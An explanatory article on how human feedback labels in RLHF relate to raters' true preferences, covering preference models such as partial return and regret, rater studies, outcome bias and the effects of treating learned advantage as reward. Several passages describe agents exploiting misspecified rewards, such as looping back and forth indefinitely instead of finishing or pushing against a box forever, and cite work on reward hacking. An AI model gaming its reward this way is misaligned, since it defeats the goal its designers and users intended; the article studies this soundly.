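# Learning from human evaluations of agent behaviour: how feedback labels relate to true preference

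## What a rating of an agent can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent on people's evaluations of its behaviour. An agent is any program that observes a situation, picks an action and can learn to pick better ones, such as a robot controller, a game player or a chatbot. A learning algorithm fits a scoring rule to the evaluations, and the agent practises until it scores well. Developers use the method when they can recognise good behaviour but struggle to write a formula for it. Each recorded evaluation is a *label*, and the person who gives it is a *rater*. Researchers often call these labels "preferences", though a label can also record something other than what the rater prefers.

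A person whose opinion hasn't changed can label the same behaviour good or bad, depending on the question they are asked. Suppose a robot arm moves a block from the left side of a desk to its exact mark on the right, carrying it low over the owner's full cup of coffee. Nothing spills, but the owner would rather the arm had gone round the cup. If an experimenter asks the owner to choose between this clip and one of the arm going round, the owner picks the second. If asked whether the result was good, the owner says yes, because the block is on its mark and the coffee is still in the cup. If asked whether the robot acted optimally, the owner has to guess which standard to use, since the straight route was best for speed but a mistake by the owner's own preferences.

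An experimenter can also assign the label without asking the owner. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) did this while recording the brain activity of people who watched a simulated arm pick up and place a cube. For their finest-grained label, they measured how far each of the arm's actions was from the actions of ten near-optimal policies. They used ten because several good routes can lead to the same goal. Under a scheme like this, flying over the coffee counts as near-optimal if all ten policies do it. In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that such labels may not match the participant's true judgement, and recommended exploring labels that capture preference more directly.

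A rating also depends on whose standard the rater applies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers of language models give their raters, often without saying so. A rater may answer as the designers would. A rater may also give evidence about some fact, including what the community thinks. Or a rater may exercise authority as a representative of the public, helping to settle how the system should behave. The wording of the question affects which standard the rater applies. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designers' view, while a question about what most people would find offensive calls for a report on other people. A bare "which do you prefer?" leaves room for the rater's own wants. Designers can overrule any answer they dislike if they treat raters as stand-ins for themselves, but not if they have granted raters authority.

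### States, actions and values

The rest of the subject needs a few terms from reinforcement learning, and the desk will do as an example. Shrink it to a grid of two rows and three columns. The block starts at the bottom left, the mark is at the bottom right, and the cup stands between them in the bottom middle. The *state* is the cell the block is in. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state, usually written as a probability for each action. The *reward* is a number for each step that says how desirable it is. Let the designer set it at −1 per move, so that the arm hurries, and end the episode when the block reaches the mark. The *return* is the sum of the rewards: −2 for the straight route, −4 for the way round through the top row. (Many tasks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor; this one does not.)

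Three more quantities look ahead. The *state value* V is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The *action value* Q is the return it can expect if it takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

From the starting cell, the best policy has V = −2. Moving right gives a reward of −1 and leaves one more move, so its Q is −2 and its advantage is 0. Moving up gives a reward of −1 and leaves three more moves, so its Q is −4 and its advantage is −2. An action's advantage can be positive only when it is measured against a suboptimal policy. For example, an agent that always goes round the cup has V = −4 at the start. If that agent would finish in one move from the middle cell, then moving right has a Q of −2 and an advantage of +2.

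A person who presses a "good" or "bad" button as the arm moves right might be reporting any of these numbers. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) surveyed training methods built on such feedback in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* and found that the methods' inventors had interpreted it in different ways. Some treat the press as the reward for that step, here −1. Others treat it as the value of the action given the behaviour the trainer has in mind, which is −2 if the trainer wants the short route. Others treat it as the advantage over the agent's current policy, which is positive, at +2, for the agent that has always gone round.

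### From a choice to a trained agent

Most current work starts from comparisons instead of button presses, following a procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up to video games and simulated robots. A rater watches two clips of the agent, called *segments*, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program stores both segments with the rater's choice and discards pairs the rater could not compare.

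The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for every step. To learn from choices it needs a *preference model*, an assumed formula that turns rewards into the probability of each label. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each segment, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and used the logistic formula:

P(rater picks segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

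Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives a high probability to the choices people made. The usual measure is *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, summed over all comparisons. Suppose the owner compares the two whole routes across the desk and picks the detour, while the reward model still uses the designer's values, −2 for the straight route and −4 for the detour. The formula then gives the owner's choice a probability of only 12%, and the loss is 2.13. If the model learns a penalty of 5 for the cell with the cup, the straight route drops to −7, the probability of the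 owner's choice rises to 95%, and the loss falls to 0.05. Real training makes many small corrections like this across hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

Last, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards from the reward model. Its new behaviour provides new clips to compare, and the cycle repeats. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. When they gathered comparisons throughout training, about 700 were enough for simulated robots to perform nearly as well as they did when trained on the task's real reward.

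The process is broadly the same for language models. Raters rank answers, and developers combine the rankings from several raters, fit a reward model to them and fine-tune the language model against it. As Coyne notes, some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods still need the comparisons to have a definite meaning.

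The logistic formula does not specify what people compare when they choose between two segments. One hypothesis is that they compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment. The main alternative is *regret*, the expected return lost when a segment's decisions are worse than optimal. The instructions also affect what a label means. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so the contractors were asked to judge outcomes. They were also told what counted as better. For a one-legged hopping robot, the centre of the body should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. A contractor who follows that rule is applying the designers' standard and may not care what the robot does. When the researchers wanted the same robot to do backflips, they made about 900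 comparisons themselves in under an hour, so those labels came from people who wanted the behaviour they were judging.

### Optimal for whom

The owner of the desk has a reward function too, though nobody has written it down. Say it charges 1 per move, like the designer's, and a further 5 for passing over the cup. The same two first moves then look like this, assuming the best possible play afterwards:

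| First move | Q, designer's reward | Advantage | Q, owner's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over the cup | −2 | 0 | −7 | −3 |
| Up, round the cup | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

Each move is optimal under one reward function and a mistake under the other. The label "optimal" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose reward function it refers to. The label also expresses the person's preference only if the designer's reward function agrees with the person's and the person can recognise a good decision. The two functions must favour the same actions and, if the label comes in degrees, rank the worse actions in the same order. Their numerical values can differ, since doubling every reward changes no decision.

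At least in driving, a reward function can't be assumed to rank behaviour the way people do. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning, and put their reward functions through a series of sanity checks. One check tests whether the reward function ranks two drives the same way people do, when people agree on which is better. Most of the reward functions failed the tests in the first three checks, including this one. In 13 of the publications, the designers had rewarded habits they thought would help, such as staying in lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. These were research prototypes, so the failure rate is weak evidence about cars on the road. The review also raises a difficulty that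 better engineering would not remove. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators want different things from the same car, so "the person's reward function" depends on which person is meant.

A rater can fail to recognise a good decision even when everyone wants the same thing. An owner who does not know that the arm shakes when it stretches to the far row will choose the way round to protect the coffee, while the designer, who knows about the shaking, will choose the straight route for the same reason. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). One of its assumptions is that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones when they see them, which they expect to hold less well when the rater has less expertise. Sometimes the rater cannot see the relevant facts at all. For their 2017 experiments, Christiano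 and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the simulated robots' standard rewards because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

### How an experiment can know what someone wants

To measure the gap between labels and preferences, a researcher needs to know the preference independently of the label. One way is to assign the preference. In the purest version, a program replaces the human rater and answers each comparison by picking the segment with the higher score. Christiano and colleagues used such a simulated rater alongside their human ones, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes the same method for video games, where the game's score serves as the true reward. This tests the learning algorithm cleanly but leaves out human judgement entirely.

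In the version with people, researchers first teach the participants a score. Knox and colleagues had online participants learn a delivery game in which every event had a dollar value: +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for running into a sheep, −1 for each move on ordinary road. The participants practised and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After exclusions, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people, and for every pair they could compute which segment someone who cared only about those dollars should have chosen. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught a score in the same way so they could change how people expressed a preference without changing the reward function.

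This design cannot show whether participants adopted the score as their own aim or merely worked out answers from it. The delivery study made this harder to tell by excluding anyone who preferred hitting the sheep, on the grounds that they had misunderstood or were not paying attention. That is probably right in nearly every case, but it also removes anyone who understood the score and wanted something else. People may also find it easier to report a wish they picked up in a tutorial than one about their own desk.

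People want more from an agent than a high score, even when they are paid by the point, which should make them care more about the score. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 101 people play a coin-collecting game with four different agents, at ten cents a point. How warm and how competent an agent seemed helped to predict which partners people said they preferred, even after accounting for the points they had earned.

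The same researchers also tried inferring preference from people's later choices. In a further study, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent again predicted the choice better than the score did. A choice with consequences is better evidence than a questionnaire because people have less reason to give the answer they think the experimenter wants. But a partner who seems well-meaning is also likely to leave you more points next time, so choosing to stay could reflect liking, an expectation of earning more, or both.

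The consistency of a person's ratings is also evidence of whether they reflect a genuine preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to argue that a genuine preference is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts their actual choices. Many labels may fail these tests. Passing a retest is not enough, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently rate the wrong quality. Similarly, if the desk's owner takes "optimal" to mean "fast", they will approve the flight over the coffee every time they are asked.

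Some studies can use neither approach and rely on a proxy measure instead. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions meant to produce the driving they personally preferred. There was no true reward function to compare against, so the researchers could not calculate how far the results fell short of the experts' wishes. Instead, they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the track. Everyone surely prefers fewer collisions, but such a count would not reflect an expert's wish for a gentler ride.

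## Whether people compare outcomes or decisions

A rater choosing between two clips of an agent may be comparing what happened in them, how well the agent decided, or what seems likely to happen next. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to crash swerves away with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return (the sum of rewards within the clip), because the scrape is penalised and the crash happens after the first clip ends. Knox and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that most readers would still pick the second clip. If raters do choose that way, it is a mistake for an algorithm to treat their labels as comparisons of summed reward.

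### Four ways to score a segment

Researchers have proposed several preference models for this kind of choice. The four below differ only in how they score each segment, and this score replaces the summed rewards in the logistic formula. In the table, r is the reward for a step, and V and Q are the state and action values under an optimal policy. U is the rater's estimate, which may be wrong, of the return after the segment ends.

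| Preference model | Score of a segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of r over the steps |
| Regret | Sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the steps |
| Change in expected return | Sum of r, plus V(last state), minus V(first state) |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of r, plus U(last state) |

Partial return can be calculated from the clip alone. The regret model adds up advantages. Under the best possible play, no advantage can be above 0, so a perfect clip scores 0 and each mistake lowers the score by the return it loses. Regret is this score with the sign reversed, so low regret is good. Change in expected return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat as a separate model, is the return the agent collects during the clip plus the return it can still expect at the end, minus the return it could expect at the start.

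In the example of the desk with the coffee cup, suppose two clips each show a single move from the starting cell, scored with the designer's reward of −1 per move. The arm moves right, over the cup, in one clip and up in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −1, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving up has an advantage of −2, so the regret model gives moving right an 88% chance. Change in expected return gives the same 88%. The expected return at the start is −2. Moving right collects −1 and leaves −1 still to come, so the change is 0. Moving up collects −1 and leaves −3 still to come, so the change is −2.

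The match arises because, in a task without chance, an action's value is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to: Q(s, a) = r + V(next state). Substituting this into the regret score makes every state value in the middle of the segment appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the change in expected return.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) introduces bootstrapped return to allow for mistaken raters. In its example, a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and compares a one-step clip heading left with a two-step clip. The shorter clip has a smaller total penalty, so its partial return is higher. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end will probably still choose the longer clip, while one who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right,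 will choose the shorter one. The two raters have the same goal and disagree only about what happens next. The regret formula can't represent that disagreement, because its V and Q assume the rater has the facts right.

All four models make the same prediction if a task involves no chance and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. For the two complete routes across the desk, worth −2 and −4, every formula gives an 88% chance that the rater prefers the straight route. Bootstrapped return also reduces to partial return whenever both clips stop in the same state, since the rater's estimate then cancels out. The choice of model makes no difference in most chatbot training either, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, because the rater compares single answers and there are no later steps for the models to treat differently. It does matter for robots, games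 and agents that work through a task in many steps.

### A winning lottery ticket

Regret differs from the other three when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 0.001. Buying one loses 0.90 on average, and not buying is worth 0, so the best policy is not to buy. A rater compares a clip of an agent buying a ticket with one of an agent walking past the shop.

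| Clip | Partial return | Chance of being picked over not buying | Regret | Chance of being picked over not buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | 99 | almost 100% | 0.9 | 29% |
| Losing ticket | −1 | 27% | 0.9 | 29% |

Partial return and regret give the losing ticket nearly the same score but differ widely on the winning ticket, because partial return counts the prize and regret counts only the decision to buy, which was equally bad in both clips. Change in expected return and bootstrapped return also count the prize, since the draw is over and nothing follows it.

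*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes partial return as a model of outcomes only, and regret as a model of either outcomes or decisions. In a deterministic task, regret can be read as a judgement of outcomes, because its formula reduces to rewards and state values. Only a task with some randomness can show whether a rater is judging outcomes or decisions. Knox and colleagues (2022) suspected that people can judge both, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested this.

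### What unlimited labels would reveal

Which kind of label would be most useful to a learner is a separate question from which model describes people best. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited labels for every possible pair of segments would be enough to find the right behaviour. More exactly, any reward function that fits those labels as well as possible must have the same optimal policies as the hidden reward function that produced them, though its reward values may differ.

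They prove that regret passes this test. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only for segments in which every action is optimal. The labels rank all segments, so the optimal ones are together at the top. Those segments show which actions are optimal in which states, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. A learned reward function that reproduces the labels produces the same ranking, so it has the same top segments and the same optimal policies.

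The simplest case where partial return fails is a choice between a safe move worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A rater who compares partial returns without error prefers the win to the safe move and the safe move to the loss in both cases, so no algorithm could recover the right policy from those labels, however many it had. A rater who compares regret would label the winning and losing gambles as tied and prefer both to the safe move when the prize is 11, but prefer the safe move to both when the prize is 9.

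If raters sometimes make mistakes, their error rate would reveal the size of a prize, given enough labels. Under the logistic formula, someone would pick the safe move over an 11-point win about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a 9-point win about once in 8,000. In practice this is unreliable. Knox and colleagues simulated grids containing gambles, with 3,000 labelled pairs per grid, and tested each preference model on labels generated by that same model. When a gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000, partial return failed on all ten grids with error-free labels and succeeded on all ten with noisy labels. When a gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, it failed on all ten with either kind of label. Regret produced near-optimal behaviour every time. They also object in principle to a method that needs people to make mistakes in exactly the right pattern.

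The problem arises even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 3, or take a detour of two moves with a penalty of 1 each. A rater who sees one move at a time prefers either detour move to the direct exit. The rater would have the same preference if each detour move had a penalty of 2, even though the detour's total penalty of 4 would make the direct exit the better choice. Knox and colleagues give a similar counterexample for segments of any fixed length.

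There is another ambiguity that noise doesn't help resolve. If we add 2 to every reward on the desk, each move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so partial return predicts the same labels. But the arm can now earn more by wandering about forever than by reaching the mark. Regret does predict different labels, because the optimal actions have changed. Knox and colleagues think this may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to last the same number of steps, which makes a constant shift harmless.

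Partial return is still useful despite these problems. On 100 randomly generated, deterministic delivery maps, it did moderately worse than regret. Some clips ended early to remove the ambiguity about constants. With 30 simulated labels, regret led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a similar result for bootstrapped return, but theirs does not require the rater to understand the environment. They assume that some reward function captures what the rater wants from whole futures, and that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under those assumptions, whenever a reward function and a value function together reproduce the rater's choices, the reward function alone ranks whole futures as the rater does. The rater's mistaken beliefs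 are absorbed into the value function, so they don't affect this ranking.

The theorem avoids the safe-or-risky problem by assuming comparisons between clips of every length. If the agent could gamble repeatedly, a rater could compare a clip containing one win and one loss with a clip of two safe moves. The gambling clip would total 1 if the prize were 11 and −1 if it were 9, while the safe clip would total 0 in both cases.

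Marklund and Van Roy also tried the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One rater wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around, so the two often disagreed about clips. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. That is a lot for 25 cells, so protecting against mistaken beliefs may require many comparisons. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

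### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues used their delivery game to test which formula describes real raters, with clips three moves long. They wanted a map on which people would find bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to work out. They also chose many pairs of clips on which partial return and regret disagreed. They excluded 93 of the 143 participants based on checks of understanding and attention. They then fitted each model to some of the remaining 50 participants' choices and measured how well it predicted the choices they had held back.

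| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Free weights | 0.55 | 58% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability, as a geometric mean. Regret fits better than partial return, but 56% is still close to chance. Either people were answering inconsistently or many of their choices depended on something that neither formula includes. Allowing for raters who sometimes answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to any of the models here.

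The most informative row is the free-weights model, which scores a segment by a weighted sum of the value of its first state, the rewards along the way and the value of its last state, with the weights fitted to the data. Partial return predicts weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret predicts −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the rewards count for 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. So participants gave the agent's prospects at the end of the clip almost as much weight as the money it made during the clip, but they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model predicts. That puts them midway between regret and a bootstrapped return with correct beliefs, which ignores the starting position.

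Another analysis supports the same conclusion without relying on the logistic formula. Knox and colleagues grouped pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, either one dollar or two. Within each group, people still tended to choose the clip in which the agent's prospects had improved more between the first state and the last, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Marklund and Van Roy also see a sign of this in the 2017 experiments, where the reward models Christiano and colleagues fitted to human choices assigned credit for future rewards.

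The researchers then trained agents on the human labels. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although agents trained with the regret model nearly always earned slightly more reward. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

This comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers collected a second round of labels specifically to help it. After the first round of 1,437 labels, the partial return model drove far worse than an agent moving at random. It scored −12.7, against 0.999 for regret, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. The second round added pairs in which one clip reached the end of the episode sooner than the other. The first failure is weak evidence about what people compare, though. Removing only the clips that ended early brought the score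 back down to −12.7, so the cause was the ambiguity about adding a constant to every reward, which would have hurt the partial return model even if every participant had compared partial returns.

Teaching people how scoring worked may also have encouraged them to look ahead. Someone who has just practised driving to a $50 destination has good reason to favour a clip that ends near it. A person with no instructions, watching an unfamiliar robot, might look ahead much less.

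More importantly, the game involved no chance, which makes regret and change in expected return the same quantity, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress. So although the study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, it can't show whether they were judging the driver's decisions or the position the driver ended up in.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Psychological research on decisions involving luck fits poorly with the regret model. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision more highly when it happens to turn out well. Baron and Hershey described it in 1988 in a series of experiments, the first of which had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated that first experiment online with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

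Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the version, either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and all rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the man had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Participants had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before rating the decision, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

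The decision and the odds were identical in both versions, so the regret model predicts no difference, while partial return and change in expected return both predict one. The question was also explicitly about the quality of the decision, which should have favoured the regret model. A vaguer question such as "which do you prefer?" presumably lets the outcome influence answers even more.

Most participants would probably not consider this a bias. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether the outcome should count, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Even people who said the outcome should not count gave higher ratings after a success, by about 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

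Raters in RLHF usually see two clips side by side, which should make it easier to notice that the decisions were the same. According to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, outcome bias shrinks but does not disappear when the same person judges both outcomes. In Baron and Hershey's original experiment, where each participant saw both, the effect was between 0.21 and 0.53. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a much larger effect of 1.69 for 46 people who rated parents' decisions with good and bad endings. That figure is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much the gap varied from person to person, so it is not comparable with figures from separate groups.

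It is unclear how far these results apply to people watching a robot. Readers of the medical story knew the odds, so the outcome gave them almost no new evidence about the decision. The owner of the desk may have no idea how likely the arm is to knock over the coffee. If it does, the spill is evidence that the route was a bad one, and marking the clip down is reasonable even for an owner who cares only about decisions. So a rater whose labels follow outcomes may still be judging decisions. A clearer test would use an agent whose risks the rater already understands, and the medical experiments are the best available guide to that case. They suggest that raters would label a bad decision too favourably if it turned out well, as when an agent buys a lottery ticket that wins.

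### Whose best play the rater has in mind

The delivery game only partly supports the regret model's assumption that people can recognise optimal behaviour. Regret predicted choices better than partial return did, even on a map where the best route was hard to find. But to judge whether a driver did as well as possible, a person has to work out what was possible from the starting position, and participants gave that factor only half the weight it should have had. Marklund and Van Roy object more broadly that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people can't make well themselves, and that it is unrealistic to expect raters to know the best move in those tasks.

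A rater might also know the best move and still not want the agent to attempt it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so under the regret model a rater should prefer it. But a rater who expects the car to wobble will choose the inland road. The paper's belief-based model keeps the regret formula but defines V and Q as the values the agent would get under the policy the rater imagines it following, which need not be the optimal one.

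To find out whether such beliefs affect labels, they showed people pairs of simulated driving clips. In both clips, the car followed the same path legally, but in one it drove quickly with less room for error, and in the other it drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If each person in the crash group were paired with each person in the good-driving group, the share of pairs in which the crash-group member chose cautiously more often would be about 31 percentage points higher than the share in which the other person did.

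Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people more careful about driving in general. The researchers tried to check this by asking which skills the car still needed to learn, and the crash group expressed more concern about its safety. So the study supports the idea that raters have a particular driver in mind, but it doesn't show how precisely they imagine that driver.

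In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters who wrongly expected perfect play could produce worse or better training than raters with accurate beliefs. They made the agent act at random some of the time and generated labels from raters with different beliefs about how often it did so. When the agent acted at random half the time, labels from a rater who expected perfect play led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for a rater who knew the true rate. When the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, labels from the rater who expected perfect play led to the higher return, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

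### Unfinished work and complete runs

The same issues come up when a language model works through a problem in steps. A half-finished solution has usually earned no reward, so all half-finished solutions are equally good by partial return. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people instead compare where each attempt is likely to lead with the best alternative, so the framework trains on regret rather than reward so far. Similarly, a reader checking a proof may prefer a promising first line to a dead end of the same length. It is less clear that a rater could do this for a long piece of software, because they may not be able to work out the best alternative.

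Other recent work does not assume that raters know the best alternative. *SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret. It includes a form of action value, so the end of a clip can count for more than the reward collected there, and argues that this requires raters to know less about how the task works than regret does. On this view, people may learn much of what they need from the clips themselves and extrapolate from there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return with the optimal value function, which assumes that the rater's expectations are correct. This is convenient for theory, but it gives up the tolerance for mistaken beliefs that Marklund and Van Roy designed the model to provide.

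Researchers can also avoid the choice by asking about complete runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated raters, citing the finding by Knox and colleagues that partial return poorly predicts how people label short segments. When two runs start in the same state, continue to the end of the episode and involve no chance, comparing them by total reward gives the same label as comparing them by regret, so the simulation needs no assumption about which one people use. But a single label on a long run doesn't show which steps led to it.

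## What is learned when the assumed judgement is the wrong one

Most RLHF software assumes that raters compare partial return, although regret better fitted people's choices in the delivery game. In 2023, Knox and colleagues showed that if the labels come from regret instead, this software learns the optimal advantage function and then trains the agent as if that function were a reward.

### Advantage used as reward

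The partial return and regret preference models use the same logistic formula, and both score a segment by summing a function g(s, a) over its steps. This function is the reward r if raters compare partial return, and the optimal advantage A* if they compare regret. A* is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The learner can't observe g, so it fits an estimate to the labels, using the same procedure in either case. If the labels reflect regret, the estimate approaches A*, but a program written for partial return still passes it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as reward.

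If the estimate of A* is exact, mistakenly using it as the reward leaves the optimal policies the same as under the true reward. This holds even though the algorithm sums advantages over the future and each advantage already takes the future into account. An agent rewarded with A* can never collect more than 0 in total, and it collects 0 only by choosing a best action every time.

### An agent that never finishes

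Real estimates contain errors, and one kind of error can ruin the result. In a grid where every move gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at a goal, the best possible return from d moves away is −d. A move towards the goal has an advantage of −1 − (d − 1) + d = 0, and a move away has an advantage of −1 − (d + 1) + d = −2.

As with rewards, comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal whether the learner has added a constant c to the value of every move. Suppose it happens to settle on c = 1.5:

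| Move | True reward | Advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| One of each | −2 | −2 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned values gains 1 point every two steps by moving back and forth. It never reaches the goal, because doing so would stop it from collecting these points. The same happens whenever c is above 1.

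A negative constant can make an agent quit too early. Suppose the agent is ten moves from the goal and next to an exit that ends the episode with a penalty of 20. Taking the exit has an advantage of −10, and walking to the goal has a total advantage of 0. With c = −2, the exit scores −12 and the ten-move walk scores −20, so the agent takes the exit.

To remedy this, Knox and colleagues propose letting some clips continue past the end of an episode. They treat a finished task as a state that the agent can't leave, where every further step earns 0. One clip might then show a single move to the goal followed by one step in that finished state, while another shows two moves towards the goal. The two clips have equal regret, since both contain only optimal moves. With c = 1.5, however, their learned totals are 1.5 and 3, so the model predicts that raters will pick the two-move clip 82% of the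 time. If the labels split evenly instead, fitting the model to them moves c towards 0.

A designer who is sure the labels come from regret can simply have the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Adding a constant to the learned advantages doesn't change which action ranks highest, and the agent needs no further reinforcement learning.

### How much harm the mistake does

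To measure the harm, Knox and colleagues generated labels from the regret model and compared two agents. One used the learned advantage as a reward, and the other took the action with the highest learned advantage. On 30 random grids, the first agent performed poorly when no clip continued past the end of an episode. Adding such clips brought the two agents' performance much closer together.

The researchers then did 1,080 training runs on 90 very small grids, varying the number of labels, the length of the clips and whether the simulated raters made errors. The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from the highest total of learned values around any loop, meaning a path that returns to where it started. An agent that treats the learned values as reward will circle forever if a loop's total is above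 0, and will always finish if every loop's total is negative. Which behaviour is right depends on the task. Nobody has yet explained what determines the loop totals, so a designer can't rely on them to produce the right behaviour.

Using advantage as reward can speed up learning. In the grid, the true reward is −1 for every move, so an agent must reach the goal before it can learn which direction was right. The advantage is 0 for a good move and −2 for a bad one, so the agent can learn this immediately. Researchers call this kind of help *reward shaping*. On 100 random grids, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, needed less practice with a learned advantage function than with the true reward, and less still with the exact advantage function. The advantage function was learned from 100,000 error-free labels, far more than people would usually provide.

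The help depends on the environment in which raters gave their labels. On the desk with the coffee cup, moving right from the start has an advantage of 0 under the designer's reward, and going round has a penalty of 2. Suppose someone puts a box in the middle cell, so that pushing right no longer moves the block. An agent rewarded with the old advantages can push against the box forever without penalty, which scores better than the detour. Under the true reward, every push has a penalty of 1, so going round would soon be better.

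These results help explain why software built on partial return works as well as it does. But Knox and colleagues warn against being reassured by them, because even clips that continue past the end of an episode often leave an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

### When a whole answer is one step

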